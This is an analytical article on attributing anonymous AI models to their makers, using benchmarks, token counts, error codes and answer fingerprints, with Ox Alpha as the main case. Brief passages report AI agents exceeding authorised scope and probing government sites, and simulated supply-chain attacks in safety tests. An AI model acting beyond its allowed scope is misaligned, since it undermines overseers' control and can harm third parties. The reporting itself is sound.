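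Tabbit's *X @winkey_h* (2026) reports that another tester, who posted as Wenqi/Kevin on the same day, found that Ox Alpha scored about 63% on a subset of DeepSWE and placed it slightly behind Grok 4.6. The publisher, a browser company, could not recheck the post and did not know how many tasks the test covered. The Cypriot newspaper Politis later reported about the same score without naming the tester.

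Results from the full DeepSWE test, which became available after Z.ai claimed Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash, put its average below those of two models it had seemed to beat. Together AI's *GLM-5.3 vs. GLM-5.3 Flash on DeepSWE* (2026) analysed 448 attempts across all 113 tasks and found a success rate of 63.4%, give or take 4.1 points. Qubrid gives 63.4 as Z.ai's own figure, but this may not be independent confirmation, because both could come from the same runs. GLM-5.3 reached 69.0% on the same tasks. Claude Fable 5 had scored 70%, give or take 4 points, according to a June copy of the DeepSWE table in theanonymousone's *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (2026). Ox Alpha also trailed Fable 5, 83% to 90%, on a separate test of work with the Ruby on Rails web framework in Kryukov and Petrov's *Agents on Rails* (2026).

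Davis misjudged the model because his sample was small. He correctly assigned it to Z.ai's GLM family, but he concluded that it was clearly stronger than GLM-5.3 and looked like an early version of the next generation. The model was actually a smaller, cheaper one that Z.ai had distilled from GLM-5.3. As MindStudio noted, an already public result showed Ox Alpha scoring below GLM-5.3 on Kingbench, another set of coding and reasoning tasks (87.5% versus 91.25%).

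Small subsets mislead partly because equally good models solve different tasks. Snorkel AI (2026) found that three leading models each solved 33 tasks on its programming test, but only 13 tasks were solved by all three. In Together AI's comparison of GLM-5.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE, the correlation between their results on individual tasks was only 0.43. Someone who picks ten tasks from such a test can unintentionally make either model look better.

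### How ordinary models come to look exceptional

Larger samples reduce the influence of luck but won't correct a biased test. One common source of bias is contamination, where a model has seen the test questions or their solutions in training. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems from public projects, and the solutions are online. A developer ran Ox Alpha on a 50-problem version and reported that it solved 48, or 96%. That was slightly above the 95.0% that Digital Applied (2026) listed for Claude Fable 5 on the full set in June. However, according to Daily News' *Developer Reports Suspiciously High 96% Score for Ox Alpha on SWE-bench Verified*, the developer doubted the result because all 50 problems came from Django and Sphinx, two projects that are very common in training data.

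The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Of the 138 problems OpenAI audited, at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a faulty check that a model working from scratch might fail, so a very high score may be a sign of memorization. An investigator can test for contamination by writing new tasks of the same kind. If the unknown model's lead disappears on those, the lead probably came from training on the old ones.

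Selection also inflates scores. Singh and colleagues counted 27 variants that Meta tested on Arena. If a company tests that many equally good variants and publishes only the best result, that result will on average be about two standard errors too high. With a standard error of eight Arena points, the gain would be about 16 points. *Frontier Lag* treats 12 ECI points as equivalent to about 95 Arena points, so this gain is worth only about two ECI points. That could make a good model appear to set a record, but it would not explain a lead of ten ECI points.

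News coverage selects results too. Two people posted DeepSWE results for Ox Alpha on 21 August, one of 80% and one of 63%, and most of the headlines used the 80%. With a few dozen anonymous models and many testers, somebody will regularly get a startling score by chance. The remedy is to ignore the score that drew attention to a model and test the model again on different tasks.

#### Harnesses, effort and repeated attempts

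A harness can change a score more than a new generation of models does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation gave the model two scores on the same day, 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in its working text. The best earlier result was 30.16%, by Claude Opus 5 in July. If an anonymous model had scored 99.9% in an undescribed harness, its lead over Claude Opus 5 would have seemed more than twice as large as in the standard harness.

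GPT-6 Astra's ECI score of 167 was roughly on trend, although even the fair comparison, 62.7% against 30.16%, looks enormous. Single tests often go from almost impossible to nearly solved within a few months while general ability keeps rising at its usual rate. The best ARC-AGI-3 score in March was about half a percent.

Effort settings affect scores less, but still considerably. LLM Reference lists a July 2026 DeepSWE evaluation by Anthropic in which the score rose from 57.7 at low effort to 68.8 at maximum. Users of an anonymous model may not know which setting they are getting.

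A service can also make several attempts at each request and return only the best. GLM-5.3-Flash solves 63.4% of DeepSWE tasks on one attempt, but in Together AI's data it solved 85.0% at least once in four attempts. A service that ran it four times and could always recognise a correct solution would appear to offer a far better model than Z.ai had built. No real service can check solutions that reliably, but on programming tasks it can run the code to rule out some wrong ones. Unusually slow responses or a high price per request would be a reason to suspect hidden attempts.

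### The unreleased frontier

A model that passes all these checks and is well ahead of everything the public can use may still belong to a known company, because companies finish models months before they release them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. At the recent rate of about 15 ECI points a year, a seven-month delay would put a company's private model almost nine points above the public trend, which is larger than any step the public has seen.

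More recent delays have varied. In Digital Applied's mid-June list, Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified. Of Anthropic's publicly available models, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% and Fable 5 solved 95.0%. On this one test, which is a poor guide for the reasons above, public models caught up about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

Some models never reach the public. Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, not because it performed poorly (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI has published no scores showing how much better the model is, so outsiders know that a private successor exists but not how far ahead it is.

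A shelved model's lead shrinks as public models improve, but the company's overall private lead may not, because the company can keep working on its next model. By late September, OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). An estimate of the private lead should therefore account for both what companies have withheld and whether they are still training.

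OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model is stronger evidence of a large private lead, although only in one field. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by the model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so mathematicians can verify those results without access to the model. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

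If this model appeared anonymously, existing tests might not measure its lead. The publicly available GPT-6 Astra had already scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch declared the tier saturated. A much stronger model could score only two or three points higher. An investigator would have to give the anonymous model open problems and have experts or Lean check the answers, which is slow and produces no ECI value. If the model solved them, OpenAI would be an obvious suspect because it has shown that it has such a model.

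These cases justify a higher bar for saying that a model exceeds what known developers can do. GPT-4's delay suggests allowing about nine ECI points for private models, and measurement error adds about four. This puts the bar 13 points above the public trend, which is about ten months of progress. In early November 2026, that would be an ECI of roughly 182 or 183. The bar should not also include the six-point historical step, which already reflects private work, because a large public step is often the release of a model that a company has been holding.

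The allowance is the weakest part of the calculation. It is based on one old delay, and a company that uses its own models to speed up research could be further ahead than that. People with better access can use a smaller allowance. For example, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model before its release. The institute therefore knew something about the private frontier that the public did not.

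Even at 13 points, the most likely explanation may be that the model belongs to a leading laboratory. The measurement still helps by narrowing the list of possible developers. Hundreds of organisations could produce a model as good as last year's best, but very few could plausibly be ten months ahead of the best public models, and an investigator can ask each of them about it. If the fingerprint suggests a smaller company, it is more useful to compare the model with that company's earlier models and apparent compute, because even a model that only matched GPT-6 Astra would be a major surprise from a start-up with a few hundred chips.

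### Scores below a model's ability

A model can also score lower than its capability warrants. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic's safety filters flagged a request to Claude Fable 5 in the company's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and testers had to search the logs to find out. *Forty Questions* (2026) checked 96 services on OpenRouter that each claimed to offer a particular model, and one gave answers that matched the claimed model with its reasoning switched off. DeepSWE counts a timeout as a failure, so an overloaded server can also lower a score. A developer that wanted to avoid attention could limit its model on purpose, and an outside tester would have no reliable way to notice.

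## Identifying the maker from the serving stack

A developer can instruct an anonymous model not to name its maker, but disguising the whole service takes more work. The operator has to publish limits on how much text the model accepts, count tokens, process any images or video, and return an error when a request fails. Companies tend to reuse the software that does these jobs, so an investigator can compare an anonymous service with named ones without relying on anything the model writes about itself.

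Xi turned this idea into a protocol with four stages, numbered 0 to 3. The investigator recovers the settings listed when the model first appeared, searches a catalogue for named models with the same settings, compares token counts, and checks how the model behaves. Xi gives the last stage the least weight because its results are noisy and developers of anonymous models can suppress revealing behaviour.

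These measurements identify a service rather than a model. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that an eavesdropper who sees only encrypted traffic can tell AI services apart, but it likewise attributes the differences to the deployed system and not to the model's architecture alone. Two companies that run the same open weights could leave different traces, and one company could leave very similar traces with two different models.

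### Launch settings and the catalogue

Settings can change between an anonymous test and the official launch. OpenRouter listed Ox Alpha with a context window (the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once) of 1,048,576 tokens. Z.ai later launched the model under the name GLM-5.3-Flash, with a window of 1,310,720 tokens. An investigator who looked only at the later figure might wrongly have ruled out Z.ai.

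Xi takes the launch settings from old copies of the listing in the Internet Archive. He learned to do this after mistakenly comparing seven past releases with models in the current catalogue, when only one matched exactly. Five did when he used the official specifications from the time of each launch.

In stage 1, the investigator looks for models in the catalogue with the same settings. Xi applied one filter after another to OpenRouter's catalogue of 23 August 2026:

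| Setting that had to match | Models left |
|---|---|
| None | 422 |
| Context window of 1,048,576 tokens | 48 |
| Output limit of 131,072 tokens | 6 |
| Reasoning always on, with maximum effort as the default | 3 |
| Text, image and video input | 1 |

The last step, filtering for image and video input, did little to identify the maker because the one model left was almost certainly Ox Alpha itself. Xi names the three models that shared a reasoning profile as Ox Alpha, GLM-5.3 and a listing called glm-latest. The filter removed GLM-5.3, which accepted only text. The true answer, GLM-5.3-Flash, could not have been among the candidates because Z.ai had not yet released it. The useful result was the group of three, because GLM-5.3 and glm-latest both belonged to Z.ai.

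Xi was cautious about the last filter for a similar reason. A company may test a new type of input anonymously before offering it under its own name, so he recorded the difference but did not rule out GLM-5.3. He used the larger group of six in the token-count test.

The exact matching in the first two filters is harder to defend. Ox Alpha's two limits are powers of two (2²⁰ and 2¹⁷), which engineers often choose, and 47 other models had the same context window. Searching the catalogue for an identical window would also have missed the true model in three other cases. OpenRouter listed Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha with windows 1,000 tokens larger than that of GPT-4.1, the model behind both. Polaris Alpha had a window of 262,144 tokens, but GPT-5.1, the official version, had 400,000.

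### The token-count test

Most API services report how many tokens they read with each request. That number includes the user's text and any hidden prompt, the instructions that the operator adds before the text. Let T(u) be the number of tokens in a user's text u, and let T(s) be the number in a fixed hidden prompt s. The service then reports

N(u) = T(s) + T(u)

A second service with the same tokenizer but a different hidden prompt, s′, reports

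N′(u) = T(s′) + T(u)

Subtracting one from the other gives

N(u) − N′(u) = T(s) − T(s′)

The user's text cancels out, so the difference between the two services' counts should be the same for every text, regardless of length. This holds if both services report honest counts, neither changes its hidden prompt between requests, and a fixed marker separates the prompt from the text so that no token spans both.

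On 23 August, three days before the reveal, Xi sent the same five texts to Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3. Three were short questions, one was a longer passage in Chinese and one was a longer passage in English. Ox Alpha reported exactly 75 more tokens than GLM-5.3 on all five. His repeat measurements after the reveal covered four of the texts and gave these counts:

| Text | Ox Alpha | GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
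|---|---|---|---|
| Short question in Chinese | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Short question in English | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Long passage in Chinese | 198 | 123 | 75 |
| Long passage in English | 197 | 122 | 75 |

The simplest explanation for the extra 75 tokens is that the anonymous version had a longer hidden prompt. That prompt may well have included the instruction not to name the maker, since the tokens disappeared at the same time as the model stopped avoiding mention of Z.ai.

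Short texts alone would have misled him. They contain few words on which two tokenizers could disagree, and three models from unrelated companies appeared to match Ox Alpha on the short questions. Xi exposed these coincidences with a larger set of 20 texts:

| Compared with Ox Alpha | Difference on short questions | Difference on the larger set |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 | 75 | 75 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
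| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 5 |

Kimi K3 matched on the short questions only because Xi allowed a spread of two tokens there. On the larger set he allowed none, which eliminated all three models and three others from the Ernie, MiMo and Qwen families. Eliminating MiMo was useful because many people suspected its maker, Xiaomi, at the time.

However, a rule with no tolerance is fragile. In a separate set of 16 texts, Ox Alpha reported 105 tokens for one request and 20 when Xi repeated it, while the comparison models reported 30 each time. Xi discarded that text and found a constant difference of 75 tokens on the other 15. If he had kept it, his rule would have rejected the correct family. His protocol sensibly requires testers to drop unstable texts before they compare candidates.

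A constant difference does not prove that two services share a tokenizer. Tokenizers built from similar text have many tokens in common, so two different ones may happen to agree on every text in a test. Testing more texts makes this less likely, but nobody can calculate by how much, because agreement on one text makes agreement on the next more likely.

A changing difference is also ambiguous, because it may come from different tokenizers, altered counts or a hidden prompt that varies between requests. Xi regards each of these as enough to reject the idea that both services run the same model. That seems too strict, since an operator could, for example, add different safety instructions for different languages while running the same model.

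Anyone with an account could repeat the audit, which took roughly a hundred requests and ten thousand input tokens and would cost a few cents at Z.ai's later prices.

#### Pony Alpha

Token counts had already helped identify Z.ai's previous anonymous model, Pony Alpha, which appeared in February 2026. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) compared the model's token counts with those from tokenizers that anyone can download from Hugging Face. To cancel out the hidden prompt's tokens, davedean subtracted the count for a basic request from the count for the same request with a test string added. If "hello" produces a count of 2,014 and "hello elephant" a count of 2,018, the extra word takes four tokens.

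GLM-4's tokenizer gave the same token count as Pony Alpha on 16 of 17 strings. Qwen 2.5's matched on 11, and DeepSeek-V3's and Llama 3's on 10 each. These lower scores overstate the similarity to Pony Alpha, because six of the strings produced the same count with all four tokenizers and so could not distinguish them.

A 15-digit number was much more useful. Pony Alpha and GLM-4 split it into nine tokens, Qwen into 15, and the other two into five. The special markers that developers add to their tokenizers to control a model also helped. A pair of GLM's markers counted as two tokens on Pony Alpha, as it would on GLM-4, but as six or eight with the other tokenizers.

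The only mismatch was a string of three emoji, which took seven tokens on Pony Alpha and nine on GLM-4. This suggested to davedean that Z.ai had updated its tokenizer, which supported the idea of a new model. But a perfect match would also have supported the Z.ai theory, so the mismatch should not count as extra evidence for it. Under Xi's rule, the mismatch would have counted against GLM.

#### The Microsoft theory

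*What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* reports that the tokenizer analysis pointing to Microsoft was based on the belief that Ox Alpha used cl100k_base, a tokenizer published by OpenAI. The technology site Wccftech had first favoured GLM and then added Microsoft as a possibility, according to Zaobao's *智谱“认领”神秘AI模型Ox Alpha 使用量超DeepSeek一倍*.

The two readings may have conflicted less than they seemed to. Z.ai wrote in its 2024 GLM-4 technical report that it had built the model's tokenizer by merging cl100k_base's tokens with new Chinese and multilingual ones. If Ox Alpha's tokenizer descended from GLM-4's, it could easily produce the same token counts as cl100k_base on English text and code. Longer Chinese passages would better distinguish the two, and Xi's protocol requires at least one.

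### Chen's test on unseen pairs

The success with Ox Alpha doesn't show how often token counts link the right models. Chen (2026) measured this in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* using 24 pairs of named services, 12 within the same model family and 12 across different families. Chen sent both services in each pair 30 texts, which included several languages, computer code, emoji and web addresses, and repeated the whole test three times.

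Chen's rule is more forgiving than Xi's. For each pair, Chen found the most common difference in token counts and calculated

score = texts with the most common difference / texts with valid counts

A pair whose members always differ by the same number scores 1. Chen used 12 pairs to choose a threshold of 0.725, above which a pair would count as related, then tested the other 12 pairs (the holdout pairs) without changing the threshold.

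| | Development pairs | Holdout pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 12 | 12 |
| Measurable in all three repeats | 12 | 6 |
| Same-family pairs recognised | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Unrelated pairs rejected | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

In development, the method completely separated same-family pairs, which scored between 0.79 and 1, from unrelated pairs, which scored between 0.27 and 0.53. On the holdout pairs, its sensitivity, the share of related pairs it recognised, fell to 0.50, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.85.

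The test rejected both unrelated pairs, giving a specificity of 1, but two pairs are too few to establish this, and the interval runs from 0.34 to 1. A test that wrongly linked most unrelated models could still have got both right, which would matter to anyone who relied on it for alerts. The development pairs are slightly reassuring, since none of the six unrelated ones came close to the perfect score that Xi's rule requires, but Chen had used those pairs to choose the threshold.

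The test missed two related pairs. Qwen3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B scored 0.54, and dated versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro scored 0.43. The undated versions of those DeepSeek models had scored 0.79 among the development pairs. Chen could not determine why the counts diverged. DeepSeek may have changed the tokenizer, the hidden prompt or the way it wraps requests, or the gateway may have sent the requests to different hosts.

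Xi's stricter rule, which requires an exact match, would probably have done worse at recognising models from the same family. Two of the six same-family development pairs, one from Qwen3.5 and one from DeepSeek V4, never reached a perfect score, so the rule would have rejected both unless the mismatches all came from unstable texts. GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2 scored a perfect 1 in every repeat, which agrees with Xi's measurements. He may have been lucky that his main case involved a family with unusually consistent counts.

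Half of the holdout pairs produced no usable result. Three hit request limits on Chen's account, two involved Gemini models whose responses omitted token counts, and the account's data policy blocked one. One of the pairs lost to request limits was GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.3-Flash, which would have been a direct check on the Ox Alpha result. All the measurements came from a single account on one gateway, so someone using a different account or gateway might have lost more or fewer pairs.

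### Shared tokenizers and shared origin

Chen labelled pairs by the models' public names, which are an imperfect record of how companies trained them. Even so, the missed pairs show that two models can share an origin even when an outsider's measurements don't show a shared tokenizer. A company can replace its tokenizer between generations. It can also keep the tokenizer but change the text around each request, perhaps to support images, and the difference will stop being constant.

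A shared tokenizer is also not enough to identify the maker. Developers of open-weight models publish the tokenizer with the weights, and anyone may reuse it. A company that retrained GLM's weights would normally keep GLM's tokenizer. A developer that trained an entirely new model might also use GLM's tokenizer instead of building its own. Either company's model would match GLM-5.3 in Xi's test as well as Ox Alpha did.

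Two models from the same maker may be quite different. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes a model less than half the size of the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. Z.ai also changed the attention mechanism. The two models' token counts were identical apart from the fixed difference, so they revealed neither change.

Many volunteers measured Ox Alpha's tokenizer, and their agreement made the case look stronger than it was. Ben Davis found the same 75-token difference on 25 prompts, as 李 reports. The developer Shrey compared 44 strings and, according to Xi, was the first to report the constant difference. Tabbit's *Jonathan Turner* (2026) summarises a post in which all 50 test strings matched GLM-5.3, while the next-best match, MiMo, matched on 18. Tabbit could not recheck the post. These results make it very likely that Ox Alpha used GLM's tokenizer, but repeating the measurement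 cannot rule out that a different developer borrowed it.

Modelprint, a browser tool by the programmer known as unclecode, sends nine technical probes to a service and compares the responses with those of known models. Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of the nine probes, including all four token counts. No other company's model matched on more than two token counts. Unclecode warned that matching fingerprints "prove shared infrastructure, not identity", according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026).

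### Video, errors and outages

To connect Ox Alpha with Z.ai and not just with Z.ai's tokenizer, investigators needed traces that another developer would be less likely to share. Davis thought the strongest was how the model handled video. A model has to turn video into tokens before processing it, and its developer must decide how many frames to sample and how many tokens to use for each. With so many options, two developers working separately would rarely make all the same choices.

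Davis sent four test clips to Ox Alpha and to GLM-5V-Turbo, an earlier Z.ai model that accepts video. The two models' token counts were identical on all four. Both used about 147 tokens per second of video, whatever the clip's original frame rate, and more for higher-resolution frames. MiMo v2.5, Qwen 3.8 Max and even GLM-4.6V, an older Z.ai model, behaved differently.

Tabbit gives the counts as 296, 296, 884 and 1,064. The first three would fit Davis's rate exactly if the clips lasted two, two and six seconds and each count included two extra tokens, although neither account gives the clip lengths. Four clips is a small sample, but four large counts are much less likely to match by chance than the counts for four short sentences, which are similar across most tokenizers.

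Ox Alpha also rejected audio, as GLM-5V does, while MiMo v2.5 accepts it. This is modest evidence against Xiaomi and very weak evidence for Z.ai, because many models don't accept audio and an operator can switch it off.

Davis overestimated Ox Alpha's size when he inferred it from the model's speed. Ox Alpha produced text at within about 6% of GLM-5V-Turbo's speed, so he concluded that it probably had a similar number of active parameters, about 40 billion, but it had 18 billion. Speed also depends on the chips, the software and how many people are using the service, none of which he could see.

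#### Error messages

Web services report failures with standard numbers, such as 400 for a bad request, and many companies add their own codes. In Z.ai's API, 1210 means a request contains an invalid parameter, and 1214 means a particular field is invalid. Tabbit's summary reports that faulty requests to Ox Alpha returned these codes in messages byte-for-byte identical to those of the public GLM-5.3. It also reports that the messages contained traces of Java and Spring, the language and framework of the server software.

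Z.ai's error messages are evidence about who ran the server, and they help separate explanations that token counts cannot. Someone who copied or stole GLM weights and ran them elsewhere would have kept the tokenizer but would have had no reason to reproduce the error messages. A determined imitator could do so, since the codes are public, but an ordinary company retraining open weights probably wouldn't bother.

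A relay to Z.ai's API would return the same errors as Z.ai itself, but Ox Alpha's settings made a relay unlikely. Ox Alpha accepted video and had a context window of about a million tokens. Among Z.ai's public models, GLM-5.3 could handle a million tokens but only as text, and GLM-5V-Turbo accepted video but only 200,000 tokens. A reseller with ordinary access could not have obtained this combination from either model. The most natural explanation was that Z.ai was running an unreleased model on its own servers.

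#### Shared outages

Two services that always fail together probably depend on the same server. In *Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged* (2026), Netcraft, a company that investigates online fraud, applied this reasoning to websites that used Ox Alpha's name. Between the model's release and Z.ai's announcement, people registered 80 domains containing "oxalpha" or "ox-alpha", and some of the sites offered a chat window. These chat services slowed down and failed at the same times as the free API, then stopped working when OpenRouter removed the anonymous listing. Netcraft concluded that the sites were relaying requests to the API and had no connection to the developer.

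An investigator could apply the same method to a suspicious model by recording its outages alongside those of named services. This requires patience, and a single simultaneous outage is weak evidence because many AI companies rent servers from the same few providers.

### Behavioural checks and changes over time

In stage 3, an investigator tests how the model handles different inputs, whether it follows instructions to reason less, how it refuses requests, and what it knows about recent events. Xi also includes error messages in this stage, although they reveal more about the server than about the model. Classifiers extend this approach by identifying models from the style of their answers.

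Ox Alpha's knowledge of recent events was a poor guide to its version. Shrey's volunteer investigation used more than 600 requests containing 13.5 million tokens. Its knowledge tests pointed to the original GLM-5, but the launch settings pointed more accurately to GLM-5.3.

This is probably because developers often improve a model without teaching it much about newer events. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* notes that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2's existing base. Two versions with the same base may know about the same events even if one is far better at programming. After the reveal, Xi moved knowledge tests below settings and token counts in his ranking. One case is weak evidence for a general ranking, but moving them down seems right.

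An intermediary can falsify the reported token counts. Xi did this in an experiment to make a Kimi model pass for GLM-5.3, which worked until he asked the model who had made it. Investigators therefore have to check the stages against one another.

Investigators also have to repeat their measurements, because the model behind a name may change. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites studies in which services silently switched models or replaced them with weaker ones. Xi simulated such a switch by replaying stored measurements. Token counts matched his reference for GLM-5.3 exactly while that model was answering, but the difference jumped to between 71 and 73 when Kimi K3 took over. In a live test, a switch from GLM-5.3 to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini produced differences between −7 and 23.

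This approach could catch an operator who replaced one family of models with another during a test. It would miss a change between two versions with the same tokenizer and hidden prompt, a change of hardware, or a switch to a compressed copy of the same weights.

### When the evidence supports no maker

Xi grades his conclusions by how specific they are. From broadest to narrowest, they identify a model's family (such as GLM), version line (such as GLM-5.3), variant (such as Flash), or exact checkpoint (one saved copy of the weights). His evidence on Ox Alpha was enough to identify the version line, but he did not predict that the model would be the Flash variant.

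If the evidence does not support even a family, the protocol returns "cannot attribute". Many classifiers lack this option and always choose the closest known model. Xi gave this result for Aurora, an anonymous model with an ordinary context window of 128,000 tokens. He made a tentative guess about Owl Alpha based on its million-token window, and the guess was right. The model was later identified as Meituan's LongCat-2.0. Luck may have played a large part, because many models have windows of about that size.

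An alert system would have to distinguish three kinds of "cannot attribute" result. The investigator may have no usable measurements, as with Big Pickle, whose channel did not report token counts to Xi. The measurements may be usable but fit too many models, as with Aurora. Or they may be good but match no known model.

A failure to match would suggest a new developer only if the models were measured well. Chen's method separates failed measurements from real mismatches by giving a failed measurement no score. A score of zero would look like proof that the two models were unrelated.

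Even a good measurement that matches no known developer is weak evidence of a new one. If DeepSeek had released the dated version of V4 Pro anonymously, a tester comparing it with V4 Flash would have found a score of 0.43, which is lower than the scores of some unrelated pairs in Chen's study. The tester might then have wrongly announced a new developer.

The opposite error is more worrying for anyone looking for an undeclared programme. If such a programme borrowed GLM's tokenizer and copied a few common settings, stages 1 and 2 would point to Z.ai instead of producing "cannot attribute", and the investigator might stop looking. Error messages and a denial from Z.ai would be among the few remaining signs of the mistake.

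### How much testing the protocol has had

Ox Alpha is the only model that Xi has correctly identified with the full protocol before its maker came forward. It was a fairly easy case, because Z.ai was already the leading suspect and Davis had said he was "99% sure" it was from the GLM family two days before Xi's analysis. Xi's dated files support his account, but he did not publish a separate prediction that day, so outsiders have to trust his records.

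Xi also checked ten earlier releases whose makers had become known. Seven had launch settings that matched the official specifications, two differed by about 0.1%, one matched only partly, and none pointed to the wrong company. These results show that the settings listed for anonymous models are usually accurate. Because Xi already knew the makers and did not run the full protocol, it remains unclear whether he could have identified them from those settings.

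Xi chose the ten because he could check them, and in most cases the archived listing itself had partly revealed the model's identity. A developer with something to hide would be less likely to leave such a record.

Xi designed the protocol, ran the tests and judged the results alone. Other volunteers reached the same conclusion about Ox Alpha's family, and Chen independently found a perfect match between GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2. But nobody seems to have repeated the full protocol on a different anonymous model. Xi now advises investigators to publish a cryptographic hash of each prediction before the reveal. A hash is a short code that lets anyone check later that the text hasn't changed. He recorded a prediction for Big Pickle on 24 August 2026, with low to medium confidence, and it will become his second blind test if the maker comes forward.

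## Identifying the maker from answers and released weights

Error codes and video handling can tie an anonymous model to a company's servers, but those traces disappear if somebody else runs the same model. The model's answers depend mainly on its weights, so they should point to its family wherever it runs. If the weights are public, an investigator can also compare them directly with those of other models, which gives much stronger evidence.

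### Answers as distributions

For each token it writes, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the service usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If someone asks the same question many times, the answers form a distribution. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, models return some numbers more often than others instead of returning each about equally often. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found that Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 answered 53 most often and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time.

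Bruckner compares models with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities that two models give the answer x, and let M(x) be the average of the two. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/M(x)]

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer.

Suppose an investigator repeatedly asks two models to flip an imaginary coin. The first answers "heads" 90% of the time and "tails" 10%, while the second gives each answer half the time. The average probability across the two models is 0.7 for heads and 0.3 for tails. The sum for the first model is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3), or about 0.168. The same calculation for the second model gives about 0.126. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of these two sums, about 0.147.

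Many models favour heads when asked to flip a coin, so that task alone can't identify a model. Bruckner used ten tasks, including naming a random animal, city and colour, and asked each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. He put all 40 combinations to each of 165 models on OpenRouter, 30 times for most models and 15 times for the most expensive ones. The survey cost about $34. The median distance between two halves of the same model's answers was 0.140, compared with 0.463 for two different models. The same-model distance is above zero because about 15 answers give only a rough picture of a distribution.

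Bruckner also tested whether these distances could confirm a claimed identity, by accepting the claim whenever the distance fell below a threshold. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where true claims are rejected at the same rate as false claims are accepted, was 7.3% with all 40 combinations and 10.6% with only eight. Testing eight combinations takes about 120 one-word requests.

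Those figures come from halves of the same data, and the test was less accurate when the reference answers came from a different hosting company. In 10 of 34 such comparisons, two services that claimed to run the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models.

Bruckner's results on model families are more relevant to an anonymous release. Before a launch, nobody outside the company has a reference sample of the exact model, so an investigator can at best match it to a related model. Bruckner simulated this by removing one model at a time and assigning it to the family of its nearest remaining neighbour. He identified the right family for 59.5% of 163 models, compared with 18.4% by chance.

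The method's accuracy varied widely between families. Bruckner's published rates imply that it recognised 10 of 12 GLM models and put no other company's model in that family. It was much less accurate for DeepSeek. Of the 13 models whose nearest neighbour was a DeepSeek model, seven belonged to other families.

The survey also excluded many services relevant here. Bruckner left out models that always reason before answering, because their answers come from a different process, and models available only for free, because their daily requests are limited. Ox Alpha was free and always reasoned, so he would have excluded it on both grounds.

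### Naming one model among many

Research on identifying models from their answers largely starts from *LLMmap*, a 2024 preprint published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. In it, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese drafted about 50 questions that different models tend to answer differently, then chose the eight that worked best together. The questions include requests that models usually refuse, questions about who made the model, and sentences that mix languages. A small neural network trained on the answers recognised 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy, even when hidden prompts and other settings varied.

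That network has 42 possible outputs, so it gives a wrong name to any model released after its training. Pasquini and colleagues also built a version that turns a set of answers into a list of numbers, called a signature, and looks for the nearest signature in a database. Users can add new models to the database without retraining the network. But the network learned which differences matter by training on models available in 2024, and later models may not differ in the same ways.

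A 2026 retest suggests that this problem is real. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) stored signatures for a newer set of models and ran LLMmap on 12 of them under 18 hidden prompts. LLMmap named the right model 36.6% of the time, or 57.4% when the stored signatures covered a wider range of prompts. Age is one explanation, but many of the hidden prompts were also long, and the network had to separate more closely related models. Services have also added filters since 2024, and one common filter classified four of LLMmap's eight questions as attempts to break the model's rules.

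*Forty Questions* uses much simpler material. Its author asked 94 models 96 questions such as "Name a smell", eight times each, and counted the answers. The method estimates the probability that a model gives a particular answer as

(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)

where n is the number of times the model gave that answer, N is the number of times it answered the question, and V is one more than the number of different answers from all the models. The small constant stops one unfamiliar answer from ruling out a model completely. The method multiplies these probabilities across questions and picks the model with the highest result.

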